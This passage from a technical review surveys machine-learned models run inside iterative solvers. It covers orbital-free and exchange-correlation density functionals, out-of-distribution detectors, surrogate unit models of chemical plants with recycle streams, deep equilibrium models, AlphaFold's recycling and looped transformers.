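The next problem was a one-dimensional model of a molecule with two atoms. In *Orbital-free Bond Breaking via Machine Learning*, Snyder, Rupp and colleagues (2013) varied only the distance between the atoms, so all the training densities lay along a single curve in a 500-dimensional space. The raw derivative again made the search unstable. A flat projection gave inaccurate densities because the curve bends, so they used a projection that follows the bend. With ten training densities and two electrons, the mean error was 0.13 kcal/mol on exact densities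 and 0.93 kcal/mol on densities found by the loop.

Each projection stops the loop from using the learned derivative in the missing directions but doesn't correct the derivative there. The method therefore works only if the answer lies close to the training data.

### A sum that drifted

In *Nuclear energy density functionals from machine learning* (2021), Wu, Ren and Zhao applied the method to atomic nuclei. They trained a model on 30,000 densities of protons and neutrons for helium-4, oxygen-16 and calcium-40. Its test errors were mostly below 1 keV, while the energies ranged from tens of thousands to more than a million keV.

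In the loop, projections with a fixed number of directions were stable only up to three, which was too few for accurate results. Wu and colleagues therefore started with one direction and added another every 50 passes, which lets the density approach the answer before the less reliable directions are added. For helium, this gave a kinetic energy of 35.20 MeV, compared with 36.33 MeV for the fixed projection with three directions. The correct value was 35.21 MeV.

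A second instability arose when the density no longer added up to the number of particles in the nucleus, as a nuclear density must. Every training density had the correct total, but early in the search an inaccurate derivative changed the total slightly. The error then grew with each pass, much like the gap between x1 and x2, until the calculation could not converge. Rescaling the density to the correct total on every pass solved the problem.

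With both repairs, the loop's total energies were within 0.5 per cent of those from the standard method, but its errors were still much larger than the test errors. The average kinetic energy it found for oxygen was off by about 940 keV.

Rescaling works when the relationship that the training inputs satisfy is a known equation. When nobody can write the relationship down, another option is to add training data that violate it. Remme, Kaczun and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Accurate Orbital-Free DFT Powered by Machine Learning*, did this for real organic molecules. An earlier functional, M-OFDFT, had predicted the molecules' energies well, but following its derivative to search for the lowest-energy density led to unphysical densities. Remme and colleagues added random disturbances to the calculations that generated the training densities, and trained on the correct derivatives as well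 as the energies. The search then converged for all of the roughly 13,000 test molecules, with a mean energy error of about 0.4 kcal/mol.

Wagner, Ickler and colleagues (2026), in *Orbital-Free Surrogate Functionals Yield Transferable Interatomic Potentials and Electron Densities*, report that small changes to a network's design could remove the energy minimum needed to find the right density, or move it far from that density. They trained on densities that the model's own search visited, and penalised any step that failed to shrink the distance to the right density by a set factor. Their searches converged with every network design they tried.

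### Detecting inputs unlike the data

A program can also check whether each iterate still resembles the training data. A common method is to train several models from different random starts and measure how much their predictions differ. If each model of x1 and x2 has a different value of c, the models agree while x1 equals x2 and disagree once x1 and x2 differ.

Another check is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how many standard deviations an input is from the training average, accounting for how the variables move together. If the gap between x1 and x2 has a standard deviation of 0.001 in the data, a gap of 0.01 stands out even when both values are ordinary on their own. If the gap never varies in the data, the formula divides by zero. A common fix, the pseudo-inverse, ignores every direction without variation, so it would miss a change in this gap.

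Both checks work well in some tests. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) examines models of an instability in fusion reactors. Disagreement among five networks rose with the Mahalanobis distance, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 means the same order and 0 no relation), and prediction errors rose with disagreement. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two tests in which the usual correlations between variables broke down, as in the x1 and x2 example. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.91 and 0.90 for detection, and disagreement scored 0.81 and 0.91. A method that estimates how densely the training data cover each region scored only 0.53 and 0.65.

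Disagreement between an ensemble's models is a less reliable sign of error far from the training data. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues studied networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of carbon atoms in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025). They built ensembles of 100 models in four different ways, then compressed and stretched crystals to move the inputs away from the training data. Disagreement rose at first, but more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For diamond, most of the correct energies lay outside the range the ensembles indicated. A more modern type of network was also overconfident.

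High disagreement can therefore warn that an input is far from the training data, but a distant input can also produce low disagreement. Kurniawan and colleagues tested whether the drop occurs because the networks' internal signals saturate, meaning they reach their maximum values. They found the same saturation near the training data, so saturation cannot fully explain the drop.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) tested three ways to detect unreliable predictions from two large models of atoms. The detectors used distance to the nearest training examples, a small network trained to predict the error, and disagreement among several output layers. On familiar materials, all three had positive rank correlations with the error, although distance reached only 0.20 to 0.26. On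 seven sets of molecules attached to surfaces, which were unlike the training data, the correlations ranged from negative to 0.76. A negative correlation means that the detector's uncertainty score tended to be lower for worse predictions.

Distance from the training data also performed close to chance at spotting structures that had settled into the wrong shape. A molecule that has slid to the wrong place on a surface can still have the same nearest neighbours in the training data. Training the detectors further on examples from the two hardest sets turned the negative correlations positive, but this requires correct answers for the new kind of input, which the user often lacks.

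The alarm threshold is another weakness. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), Mahalanobis distance detected every out-of-distribution case in tests with an inspection robot, but it tended to overfit the examples used to set its threshold.

Distance checks can miss errors in rollouts. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses the average Mahalanobis distance of a simulated accident's states from the training data to decide whether to trust the simulation. According to the paper, an incorrect rollout can stay near the training states, and averaging over time can hide a short excursion away from them.

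False alarms are also a problem in a solver, because an early iterate can be far from the training data without making the final answer less accurate. Wu and colleagues started some searches from densities outside the training range, and these still converged to accurate answers. A program that stopped at the first unfamiliar input would have ended those searches before they converged.

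## Unit models of a chemical plant joined by recycle streams

Chemical engineers describe a plant with a *flowsheet*, a diagram of its process units, such as reactors and distillation columns, and the streams between them. If every stream ran forward, a program could simulate the whole plant by running each unit's model once, in order. But many plants have *recycle streams*, which carry unused material back to an earlier unit, so the program has to solve a loop.

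### How a program solves a recycle

A tutorial for DWSIM, an open-source process simulator, uses a simple plant. Fresh material enters at 1 kg per second, and 30 per cent of everything that passes through returns to the start.

To solve the loop, the program cuts it at one stream, the *tear stream*, guesses that stream's flow, temperature, pressure and composition, and runs the units in order until it has calculated the stream again. For a loop of three units, one pass is the function

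f(x) = u₃(u₂(u₁(x)))

where x is the guess and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the unit models. The answer is the fixed point, where f(x) = x. Any stream in the loop can be the tear stream. Engineers pick one by eye in simple flowsheets and use an algorithm in complicated ones.

Solvers differ in how they choose the next guess. Esders and colleagues compared four. *Direct substitution* simply uses whatever came back:

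xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ)

In the DWSIM example, f(x) = 0.3(1 + x). Starting from zero, the guesses for the recycle flow are 0.3, 0.39, 0.417 and 0.425 kg per second, and they converge to 0.429. Each pass multiplies the error by 0.3, so the map is a contraction.

*Wegstein's method* estimates the slope of f from the last two guesses:

a = [f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁)] / (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

It then moves to the point where a straight line with this slope would have its fixed point:

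xₖ₊₁ = [a·xₖ − f(xₖ)] / (a − 1)

*Newton's method* does the same with the exact slope, f′, and needs only one guess to start:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − [f(xₖ) − xₖ] / [f′(xₖ) − 1]

Esders and colleagues correctly describe a search for the zero of f(x) − x, but they print this formula without the −xₖ and the −1 in the fraction, so it would find where f is zero. In the DWSIM example, where f is a straight line, Newton's method gets from 0 to 0.429 in one step. With many variables, the division becomes a calculation with the loop's Jacobian. Neural networks suit this method because a program can calculate their derivatives exactly.

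The fourth solver, *BFGS*, is a general minimisation method. It estimates curvature from earlier steps, uses that estimate to choose a direction, and then searches for a suitable step length.

For ordinary simulations, Equinor's *Recycle Convergence Acceleration Guide* recommends direct substitution for simple recycles and Wegstein's method for those that converge slowly or oscillate. When many variables are tightly coupled, it recommends Broyden's method, a variant of Newton's method that estimates the Jacobian as it iterates.

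Newton's and Wegstein's methods can find the fixed point of a loop that amplifies errors. If f were a straight line with a slope of 1.2, direct substitution would move away from the fixed point, but both of the other methods would still find it. No solver can correct the error when the learned model has the wrong fixed point. Suppose a plant with a fresh feed of 1 kg per second returns 95 per cent of its material, so that the correct recycle flow is 0.95/0.05 = 19 kg per second. A model that puts the share one percentage point too high, at 96 per cent, has its fixed point at 0.96/0.04 = 24 kg per second, which is 26 per cent too high.

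Engineers also try to start from a guess close to the solution. *Context is all you need* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds flowsheet simulations. The agent first treats the recycle as an outside feed with a fixed, carefully estimated flow, and connects the stream to the rest of the plant only after that simulation works.

### The cumene plant

Esders and colleagues wanted a method that could eventually learn from a real plant's sensors. They got their data from a detailed simulation of a well-studied process for making cumene from benzene and propylene.

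Fresh propylene joins fresh and recycled benzene, and an evaporator labelled S100 vaporises the mixture. A heat exchanger and a heater bring it to 360 °C before it enters the reactor. The hot gas leaving the reactor passes through the same heat exchanger and warms the incoming vapour. It then goes through a valve, a cooler and a separator. One distillation column returns the leftover benzene to the feed, and another purifies the cumene.

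The plant therefore has a small loop that carries heat around the heat exchanger, the heater and the reactor, inside a large loop that carries benzene around most of the plant.

The researchers ran the simulation to a steady state 397 times, using 357 of the results for training and 40 for testing. They changed one of six settings at a time, such as the benzene feed or the reactor's inlet temperature, and the simulation calculated everything else. A stream has up to 16 variables, but in data like these they vary together in only a few ways.

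Each of the 14 units had its own neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Together the networks had 178,000 parameters. On true inputs, each network had an R² of at least 0.998.

When the researchers treated the small loop as a separate plant and joined the three networks, all four solvers converged to the same correct answer.

In the full flowsheet, predictions for the cumene product got worse as the number of passes increased, whichever of the four solvers was used. Wegstein's method, which has a reputation for stability, typically did worst and varied most between experiments. The R² for the whole plant was −0.806, although it varied between sets of trained networks.

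An R² of −0.806 means the squared error was 1.8 times what it would have been if the program had ignored the feed and always predicted the average. For the worst single unit, this ratio was 0.002.

### Arrows in the wrong direction

To find out what had gone wrong, Esders and colleagues drew a phase portrait, a map of temperature and cumene content with arrows showing the direction in which the loop's derivatives would move a solver from each point. The training data occupy a narrow part of the map because few combinations of the two variables occur in steady operation. Before the repair, the arrows pointed in seemingly random directions, and many led away from the correct answer.

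This is the same problem of derivatives that the training data don't determine, but here it affects a chain of networks. The guessed recycle stream gave the first network an input unlike its training data, and each network passed its output to the next.

Direct substitution doesn't calculate derivatives, but whether it converges still depends on the derivatives of the loop. Newton's method uses those derivatives to choose each step, and it can converge even when the slope near the correct answer is slightly above one. That it also failed suggests a larger problem. Either the learned loop had its fixed point in the wrong place, or it was so irregular between the starting guess and the answer that the solver couldn't find its way to the answer. The phase portrait doesn't show which explanation is right, and the researchers did not report a spectral radius for the loop.

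### Training through the solver

To fix this, Esders and colleagues used a form of unrolled training, which trains a model on the result of several passes. They continued training the 14 trained networks together on the same 357 examples, a step they call fine-tuning.

For each example, the program starts with the known feed and the usual guess for the recycle. It runs the flowsheet with a chosen number of solver passes, k, and compares the predicted stream after every unit with the true one. It then works backwards through all the passes to calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors, and adjusts the parameters of all the networks. The quantity it reduces is

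the average of (predicted stream after k passes − true stream)²

over all the streams and all values of k from 0 to 10. With k = 0, the units run once on the initial guesses, and training already rewards them for getting close to the correct answer.

Networks fine-tuned with only two passes predicted best after two passes and worse after more. Once the solver reaches a fixed point, further passes should not change the answer, and networks fine-tuned with every number of passes from 0 to 10 came closest to this. Fine-tuning through direct substitution worked best, even for predictions made later with another solver.

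The R² for the whole plant rose from −0.806 to 0.993. In the new phase portrait, the arrows pointed towards the correct answer from every location shown. The table gives the R² of the whole plant, the reactor, and the units that changed most. The last column gives the results of repeating the fine-tuning with S100's parameters frozen.

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | With S100 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
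| Whole plant | −0.806 | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| S100 | 0.999 | 0.585 | 0.999 |
| First mixer | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.942 |
| Second mixer | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.968 |
| Valve 1 | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Heat exchanger | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.970 |
| Reactor | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The fall in S100's score means its squared error on true inputs grew about 400-fold. Esders and colleagues do not know why this unit changed so much. One possibility is that fine-tuning tests each network on the streams that reach it inside the loop, so a network can learn to cancel an error made by the unit before it. A network that did this would give the wrong output when its input was correct.

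The frozen run shows that this change was unnecessary. No other unit lost accuracy on the same scale in S100's place, and the whole-plant score was only 0.005 lower. The frozen version is probably better for anyone who wants to use the model. Each unit is modelled separately to answer questions about the middle of the plant, such as what happens if the pressure rises after a particular unit, and a network with an R² of 0.585 is a poor guide to that.

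Fine-tuning may also make the network respond less like the real unit when its input is away from steady state. A real evaporator that receives too much benzene passes on too much benzene, whereas fine-tuning rewards the network for producing the correct steady-state stream even when its input is a poor guess. This helps the solver converge. The scores in the table come from steady states, so they cannot measure any such difference from the real unit.

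### Why other connected models worked

Bubel, Ludl and colleagues had already joined learned unit models successfully in *A Modular Approach for Surrogate Modeling of Flowsheets* (2021). They studied pressure-swing distillation, which separates a hard-to-separate mixture by distilling it at different pressures, with a recycle stream between the stages. The connected models were more accurate than a single model of the whole flowsheet. They also supplied good starting points for a commercial simulator, which often fails to converge from a bad one.

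This work differs from the full cumene plant in the size of the loop and in the training data. According to Esders and colleagues, such studies usually simulate each unit separately. A unit simulated on its own can receive any combination of inputs, including those that a poor guess would produce, whereas in a working plant the other units restrict what it receives.

Rendall, Papavasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Surrogate Models for Simulating the Amine Scrubbing Process*, also simulated each unit separately. Amine scrubbing removes carbon dioxide and sulphur compounds from gas with a liquid that the plant cleans and reuses. They ran 7,600 simulations of the absorber, 5,886 of the flash drum and 2,943 of the regenerator, choosing the inputs to cover the possible range evenly. They then trained a network for each of 24 outputs.

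These networks were less accurate than those for the cumene plant. Most had an R² above 0.95, but the lowest was 0.8. Yet when they were joined and the recycle was closed, most predictions were within 10 per cent of a full simulation. The networks also worked in a plant with two absorbers, where they took about 40 seconds and the simulator took four minutes.

| Loop | Training data | Did the joined models work? |
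|---|---|---|
| Pressure-swing distillation (Bubel and colleagues, 2021) | Units simulated separately | Yes |
| Amine scrubbing (Rendall and colleagues) | Units simulated separately | Yes, mostly within 10 per cent |
| Small cumene loop (Esders and colleagues) | Whole plant | Yes |
| Full cumene plant (Esders and colleagues) | Whole plant | Only after fine-tuning |

The small cumene loop worked with whole-plant data, so such data do not always cause failure. The comparison lacks a test of the full cumene plant with networks trained on separately simulated units, so we can't tell whether varied data would have been enough to prevent the failure or whether a large nested loop would have failed anyway. The comparison rules out low unit accuracy as the explanation, since the plant that failed had the most accurate units for which R² figures are available.

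The solver also differs, since Rendall and colleagues treated the connections between units as constraints and solved them all at once. They also required each network's output to stay within the range of its training data, because joining models makes it more likely that one will receive unfamiliar inputs. They call this a preliminary check, not a guarantee. The risk exists even with separately simulated units. In *Data-Driven Process Simulation Using Connected Surrogate Unit Models*, Schack, Lueg and colleagues (2021) found that their connected networks, which modeled hydrogen production from methane, matched a standard simulator only while each network stayed within its training range.

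Bubel, Seidel and Bortz (2025), in *Reusable Surrogate Models for Distillation Columns*, used much more varied data. They trained one network on about two million simulated columns, covering more than 160,000 mixtures of three substances, and used it for all three columns of a plant with recycles. They then ranked 37 substances that could help separate acetone from chloroform. The network's ranking was off by 3.7 places on average but correctly identified the best candidates, and the search ran about 100 times faster than with a detailed model. They solved the whole flowsheet at once, with conservation of mass as a constraint, because errors can build up when the units are run in sequence.

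Solving all the unit models simultaneously avoids the unusual inputs that the networks receive in early passes around the recycle loop. But if the fixed point is wrong, it stays the same unless the constraints add information the networks have not learned, as conservation of mass can.

Another way to get varied data is to cut the recycle before running the simulator. *Open-Loop Simulation Surrogates for Closed-Loop Global Optimization of Sustainable Processes*, a 2024 conference abstract, treats the tear stream as extra inputs that can take any value. The networks therefore learn how the plant responds to wrong guesses for that stream, and a constraint closes the loop afterwards. Simulations also ran orders of magnitude faster without the recycle to solve.

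### Choosing the plant's settings

Solving a recycle gives the plant's state for one set of operating conditions. Esders and colleagues suggest using their fine-tuned networks to find the best conditions. This relies more on a model's derivatives, because a program that searches for the highest profit must calculate how profit changes with each setting.

Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, tested learned models on this task in a simulated vinyl acetate plant with seven units and two recycles. Only the reactor model was learned. Known equations handled the rest, so the recycles themselves were not the difficulty. One type of reactor model kept the known material balances and used networks for the two reaction rates. The other used a single network for the whole reactor.

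Both types of model predicted chemical concentrations in held-out data well, with errors of about 2 and 5 per cent of the average. For each type, 20 networks with different random starts gave nearly identical predictions, so comparing them did not reveal a problem. But the settings chosen using the models were often poor. On the simulated plant, the worst settings lost about 30 per cent of the maximum profit for models with known balances, and over 50 per cent for the others. Many of the learned models had several false profit peaks, although the plant had only one peak.

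These losses occurred inside the range of the training data, so unfamiliar settings cannot explain them. The data also contained enough information to find the best settings. Dake and colleagues recovered them almost exactly by fitting the correct formulas for the reaction rates to about 0.25 per cent of the data. Networks trained directly on the reaction rates did too. But when the researchers continued training those networks on concentrations, as a real plant would require, the networks drifted away from the correct optimum. Their predicted reaction rates became less accurate, even though the fit to concentrations looked excellent throughout.

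### From simulated plants to real ones

All of these plants are simulations. Esders and colleagues acknowledge that the near-perfect unit scores for the cumene plant depended on the plant being simulated. They tested one process, and their 40 test cases came from the same ranges as the training data. The fine-tuned loop has yet to be tested with larger changes in the feed or with noisy measurements.

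Varied data are also harder to get from a real plant. Engineers can't feed arbitrary mixtures to one unit while the rest of the plant is running, and Dake and colleagues note that even the changes they made to the settings were larger than industry would normally allow. Data from normal operation therefore resemble the whole-plant data that caused problems in the cumene model.

Sensors don't measure every stream between units, so some networks may have no recorded output to train on. Esders and colleagues propose filling the gaps with simulated data. Alternatively, training through the whole flowsheet could train a unit's network from errors measured further along, provided that no two neighbouring units both lack data. If two neighbours do, engineers could merge them into one model, but they could then no longer examine what happens between them.

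## Quantum chemistry solvers and networks that repeat their own layers

A recycle solver searches for a fixed point, a stream that comes back unchanged after one pass through the plant. Quantum chemists have long searched for fixed points in a similar way, and some now put a neural network inside the loop. Other neural networks run the same layers on their own output several times before giving an answer.

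### A density that must reproduce itself

The standard form of density functional theory calculates a separate wave for each electron. The waves depend on the forces acting on the electrons, the forces depend on the electron density, and the density is the sum of the squared waves. Because each depends on the others, a program guesses a density, calculates the resulting waves, sums their squares to get a new density, and repeats until the density stops changing. Chemists call this a *self-consistent field* (SCF) calculation. SCF programs usually combine the results of several earlier passes to choose the next guess, as some plant solvers do.

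Every energy term in this calculation has a known formula except the *exchange-correlation energy*, which covers the quantum effects that the other terms leave out. Chemists choose among hundreds of approximations for it, and several groups have trained networks to replace them. Learning this term is easier than the task Snyder and colleagues gave their model, because the calculation already gets most of the kinetic energy from the waves. The loop still depends on the learned functional's derivative, however.

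In *Machine-Learning-Based Exchange-Correlation Functional with Physical Asymptotic Constraints*, Nagai, Akashi and Sugino (2021) compared two such networks, both trained on a few small molecules such as water and ammonia. The older one, from 2020, had no physical limits built in. On 144 molecules, its average error in the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms was 4.8 kcal/mol, compared with 6.2 for SCAN, a popular hand-made functional. But its SCF calculation failed to converge for 6 of 48 solids. In aluminium, the total energy was still oscillating after 30 passes. Iron barely converged within 30 passes, while silicon converged normally.

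The researchers attribute the failure to the training data, which included no metals. Electrons in a small molecule stay close to its atoms, but in a metal they spread through the whole crystal. Training inside the loop had not prevented the failure. The team had changed the network's parameters at random and kept changes that improved the results of complete SCF calculations, but all of those calculations were on molecules.

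The newer network satisfies several known physical limits exactly. If the correct value at some limiting input x₀ is f₀, the program replaces the network's output f(x) with

f(x) − f(x₀) + f₀

Suppose the correct value at x₀ is 1 and the network gives 1.3. The formula subtracts 0.3 everywhere, so the output at x₀ is 1 whatever the network's parameters are. To impose several limits at once, the program takes a weighted sum of corrected versions, with weights that leave only the matching version at each limit. One of the limits is a gas of evenly spread electrons, which resembles a metal more than a molecule.

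With these limits, the calculation converged for all 48 solids, about as steadily as with hand-made functionals. The average error for molecules fell to 3.8 kcal/mol. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the limits, because the newer network only multiplies SCAN by a correction factor. Nagai and colleagues suggest that a functional built this way will converge much like the functional it corrects.

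### How Skala learned from its own densities

Skala, a functional from Microsoft Research, uses far more data. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained its current version on about 400,000 energy differences from more accurate methods that require much more computation.

Running a full SCF calculation for every training example from the start would have been too slow. With an untrained functional, many of the calculations would also have failed to converge, and the rest would have given bad densities. The functional might then have learned errors that compensated for those densities.

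They therefore trained in two stages. The first lasted a million steps and took every density from B3LYP, an older and widely used functional. The program kept B3LYP's other energy terms, replaced its exchange-correlation energy with Skala's, and compared the total with the accurate reference. There was no loop, so each example needed only one network evaluation per molecule.

In the second stage, which lasted 20,000 steps, Luise and colleagues ran Skala in the SCF loop and trained it on the densities it produced there, with the accurate energy still as the target. This is similar to the fine-tuning of the cumene plant model, but they did not have to backpropagate through the solver's iterations.

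The reason is that an SCF calculation looks for the density with the lowest energy. Changing a parameter of the functional affects that lowest energy in two ways:

change in lowest energy = direct effect on the energy + (slope of energy with density × shift in density)

At the minimum, the slope is zero, so the second term vanishes for small changes. The program can therefore treat the final density as fixed and still get the right derivative, a result called the envelope theorem. Suppose the energy is x² − 2θx, where x is the density and θ is the parameter. The minimum is at x = θ, where the energy is −θ², so the minimum energy changes at a rate of −2θ as θ rises. Holding x fixed and changing only θ gives a rate of −2x, which is also −2θ at the minimum.

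The shortcut applies only to the quantity that the loop minimises. Training Skala to match a correct density would require the program to calculate how the density shifts. The shortcut also does not apply to streams in a plant, because they do not minimise anything that the training could use. The derivative is exact only if the calculation has converged. During fine-tuning, the program stopped after 40 passes and, if the calculation had not converged, used the lowest energy it had found.

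After the first stage, Skala was less accurate on its own densities than on those from B3LYP. Luise and colleagues tracked this gap during the second stage, using the energies of molecules held out of training, and found that it closed. But the energy error can shrink even as the density gets worse, if the functional's own error cancels the error caused by the density. So they also checked the molecules' dipole moments, which measure how unevenly the charge is spread and therefore depend directly on the density.

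This check was useful for an earlier version of Skala. At first, both energies and densities improved. Then only the energies improved, and finally the densities began to get worse while the energies kept improving. The researchers stopped training at that point. In the current version, both improved together. Its final dipole error was 4.43 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 7.09 for B3LYP, so by this measure Skala's own densities ended up better than the B3LYP densities it first learned from.

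Skala still converges slightly less reliably than hand-made functionals. In 2,734 test calculations, Skala converged at the first attempt 98.87 per cent of the time, which leaves about 31 failures. The seven hand-made functionals had between zero and three failures each. The researchers then tried a series of fallback methods, and about five Skala calculations eventually needed manual treatment. In the calculations where every functional converged at the first attempt, Skala took 9.2 passes on average and the others took 8.0 to 8.9.

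### Teaching a functional how to respond

Skala is trained on energies at particular densities, but not on how the energy should change near those densities. The computationally intensive reference methods do not provide that information.

In *Derivative Informed Learning of Exchange-Correlation Functionals*, Eberhard, Thiede and colleagues (2026) trained functionals to imitate B3LYP, which is slower to run on large molecules. They chose this less accurate target because a program can calculate its derivatives at any density. Their training compares the functionals' first derivatives with B3LYP's throughout the series of SCF passes. At the final density it also compares second derivatives, which determine how the first derivatives respond to a small disturbance.

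The full table of second derivatives is too large to compute, so the program tests eight random disturbances at each training step. It favours disturbances that the electrons respond to strongly, since errors there affect the loop most. For the first derivatives, it compares only the components that can change the density. Including the others made the results worse, probably because the network used part of its capacity on details with no physical effect.

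Across four network designs, the average error in total energy was 66 per cent lower than with training on energies and densities alone. The errors in density and dipole moment did not improve in every case. Starting points from the learned functionals also cut the number of passes B3LYP itself needed by up to half. The method is limited because even a perfect imitation of B3LYP would reproduce its errors.

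### One loop, several answers

An SCF calculation can converge to the wrong density even with a conventional functional, because the loop can have more than one fixed point. The usual starting guess treats electrons with opposite spins identically. In some molecules, the energy is lower if they occupy different regions. But at a symmetric density, the slope of the energy is zero in the direction that separates the two spins, so nothing pushes a solver that starts there to separate them.

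Luise and colleagues looked for such cases in 17 difficult molecules by adding random noise to the starting guess and running each calculation 50 times. For a molecule of two carbon atoms, calculations with the conventional functional r²SCAN converged to two different energies, even though every run met the same strict convergence test. The energies differed by 0.031 atomic units, or about 19 kcal/mol, many times the error chemists consider acceptable. Skala's errors for this molecule and two others also fell clearly when the starting guess allowed the electrons to separate.

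### Networks defined by a fixed point

An ordinary deep network passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A *looped network* applies one layer, or a small group of layers, many times. It needs far fewer parameters for the same number of operations. The user can also choose the number of passes when running it, so in principle a harder problem could get more passes.

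A *deep equilibrium model* takes this idea to its limit. Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced it in 2019. The model has no set number of passes, and its output is the fixed point itself, a state z that satisfies

z = f(z, x)

where x is the input and f is the repeated layer. A solver finds this state, often with a relative of Newton's method.

Training does not have to store the solver's intermediate states, because the fixed point's response to a change has a formula of its own. With one variable, it is

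response of z to x = (effect of x in one pass) / (1 − slope of f in z)

For the layer z → 0.5z + x, the fixed point is 2x, and the formula correctly gives a response of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With a slope of 0.99, the response would be 100. As in the bound on a learned fixed point's error, a slope close to one is a problem because convergence is slow and small changes in the parameters have very large effects on the output.

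Bai, Koltun and Kolter describe this problem in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021). As training continued, their models needed more and more passes to converge. Stopping the solver early saves time but makes the derivatives used in training inaccurate, because the formula for them assumes an exact fixed point.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian at the fixed point. The Jacobian is too large to write out, but the program can estimate this sum by multiplying the Jacobian by a random vector and squaring the length of the result. The square root of the sum is never smaller than the spectral radius, so keeping that root below one guarantees that small errors near the fixed point shrink. With the penalty, an equilibrium model for classifying images roughly matched the speed and accuracy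 of ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer network.

The penalty is stricter than convergence requires. A step that multiplies each of 100 numbers by 0.9 is a contraction, but the squared entries of its Jacobian add up to 81, whose square root is 9. The penalty therefore also suppresses harmless responses, so developers have to weigh convergence against accuracy. It acts only near the fixed points reached by the training examples, so a new kind of input may lead the solver to a region where the layer behaves differently.

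### Recycling in AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, repeats almost its whole network a few times and does not require it to reach a fixed point. Jumper, Evans and colleagues described it in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). Its input is a protein's chain of amino acids together with related chains from other organisms. One pass produces a three-dimensional structure. The next pass also receives the network's internal descriptions of the chain and of every pair of amino acids, along with the distances between amino acids in the predicted structure.

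The developers call this *recycling*. Each pass takes the original input again and adds the recycled values to it. On the first pass, the recycled values are zero.

In normal use, the first version of the program made four passes. During training, it drew the number of passes at random from one to four and measured the error only after the last. The network therefore had to produce a good structure however many passes it made, and it learned to improve structures it had produced itself. To save time and memory, the training program calculated derivatives only for the last pass, although it ran an average of 2.5 passes per example.

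Skala's training also does not account for how its inputs were produced, but the envelope theorem justifies that omission. AlphaFold does not minimise a quantity to which the theorem would apply, so the same omission is an approximation. Its training rewards the network for using an earlier pass's output well, but not for producing output that is more useful to the next pass.

AlphaFold was less accurate without recycling. The benefit of more computation varies widely between proteins. Jumper and colleagues followed the predicted structure through all four passes. The network settled on the shape of LmrP, a bacterial protein, within its first few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the parts for many layers before reaching a good structure.

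A later version for groups of proteins that bind together raised the limit from 3 repeats to 20, and stopped early if the structure barely changed between repeats. Each repeat takes about as long as the first pass, so a prediction that uses all 20 takes roughly five times as long as one with 3. Stopping early saves much of this time for easy proteins. But a wrong structure can also stop changing, so an early stop does not show that the result is good.

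### Answers that more passes spoil

A looped network may solve a problem after 20 passes and then lose the solution if it keeps running. Researchers call this *overthinking*. It defeats the purpose of looping, which is to let the network do better on hard problems by running longer.

Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues studied overthinking in 2022 in networks that learn simple algorithms. They found that a network avoided it only if it received the original problem again on every pass, which they called *recall*. They also changed the training so that a network often started from a state it had reached after a random number of passes. The network then had to improve this state with no information about how many passes had produced it, which makes it less likely to learn different actions for specific passes, such as the fifth and the tenth.

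Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, explains why recall is necessary. Without it, the input is only the starting point of the loop. If the earlier layer z → 0.5z + x becomes z → 0.5z, with x used only as the first value of z, the loop is still stable, but it converges to zero for every input, so the result carries no information about the input.

A more complicated network without recall can have several fixed points, and the input can determine which one it reaches. Labovich proves, under a mild assumption, that these points are isolated for almost all parameter settings. The network can therefore only produce answers from a fixed list, and cannot adjust an answer smoothly to the input. Training it to reach the right answer is also difficult. If the spectral radius at a fixed point is below one, the effect of a small change in the input fades exponentially.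 In the one-variable case with a slope of 0.9, the effect falls to 4 per cent of its original size after 30 passes and to about 10⁻²³ after 500. If the radius is above one, the effect doesn't fade, but the loop almost never settles at that point.

Recall removes the conflict between these two requirements. The layer receives the input again on every pass, so its starting state can stop affecting the result without the input being lost. The fixed point then varies smoothly with the input, according to the same formula that equilibrium models use in training.

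### Trained for 30 passes, tested at 500

Labovich tested this theory with small transformers that had a single repeated layer and about a million parameters. The models were trained with at most 30 passes through that layer, and every test used 500. An answer counted only if it was entirely correct.

One task was to read a row of zeros and ones and report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The networks trained on rows of 32 digits, and the hard test used rows of 512. The other tasks were sudoku and chess puzzles, where the networks trained on easier puzzles and were tested on harder ones. For comparison, Labovich trained ordinary networks with 15 separate layers and more than ten times as many parameters.

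The table shows the most accurate setting of each kind, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Network | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Looped, no recall | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Odd or even | Looped, recall | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Sudoku | Looped, no recall | 37.5% | 8.5% |
| Sudoku | Looped, recall | 57.8% | 34.7% |
| Sudoku | Ordinary | 3.9% | 0.2% |
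| Chess | Looped, no recall | 43.9% | 17.2% |
| Chess | Looped, recall | 78.3% | 41.3% |
| Chess | Ordinary | 78.0% | 40.5% |

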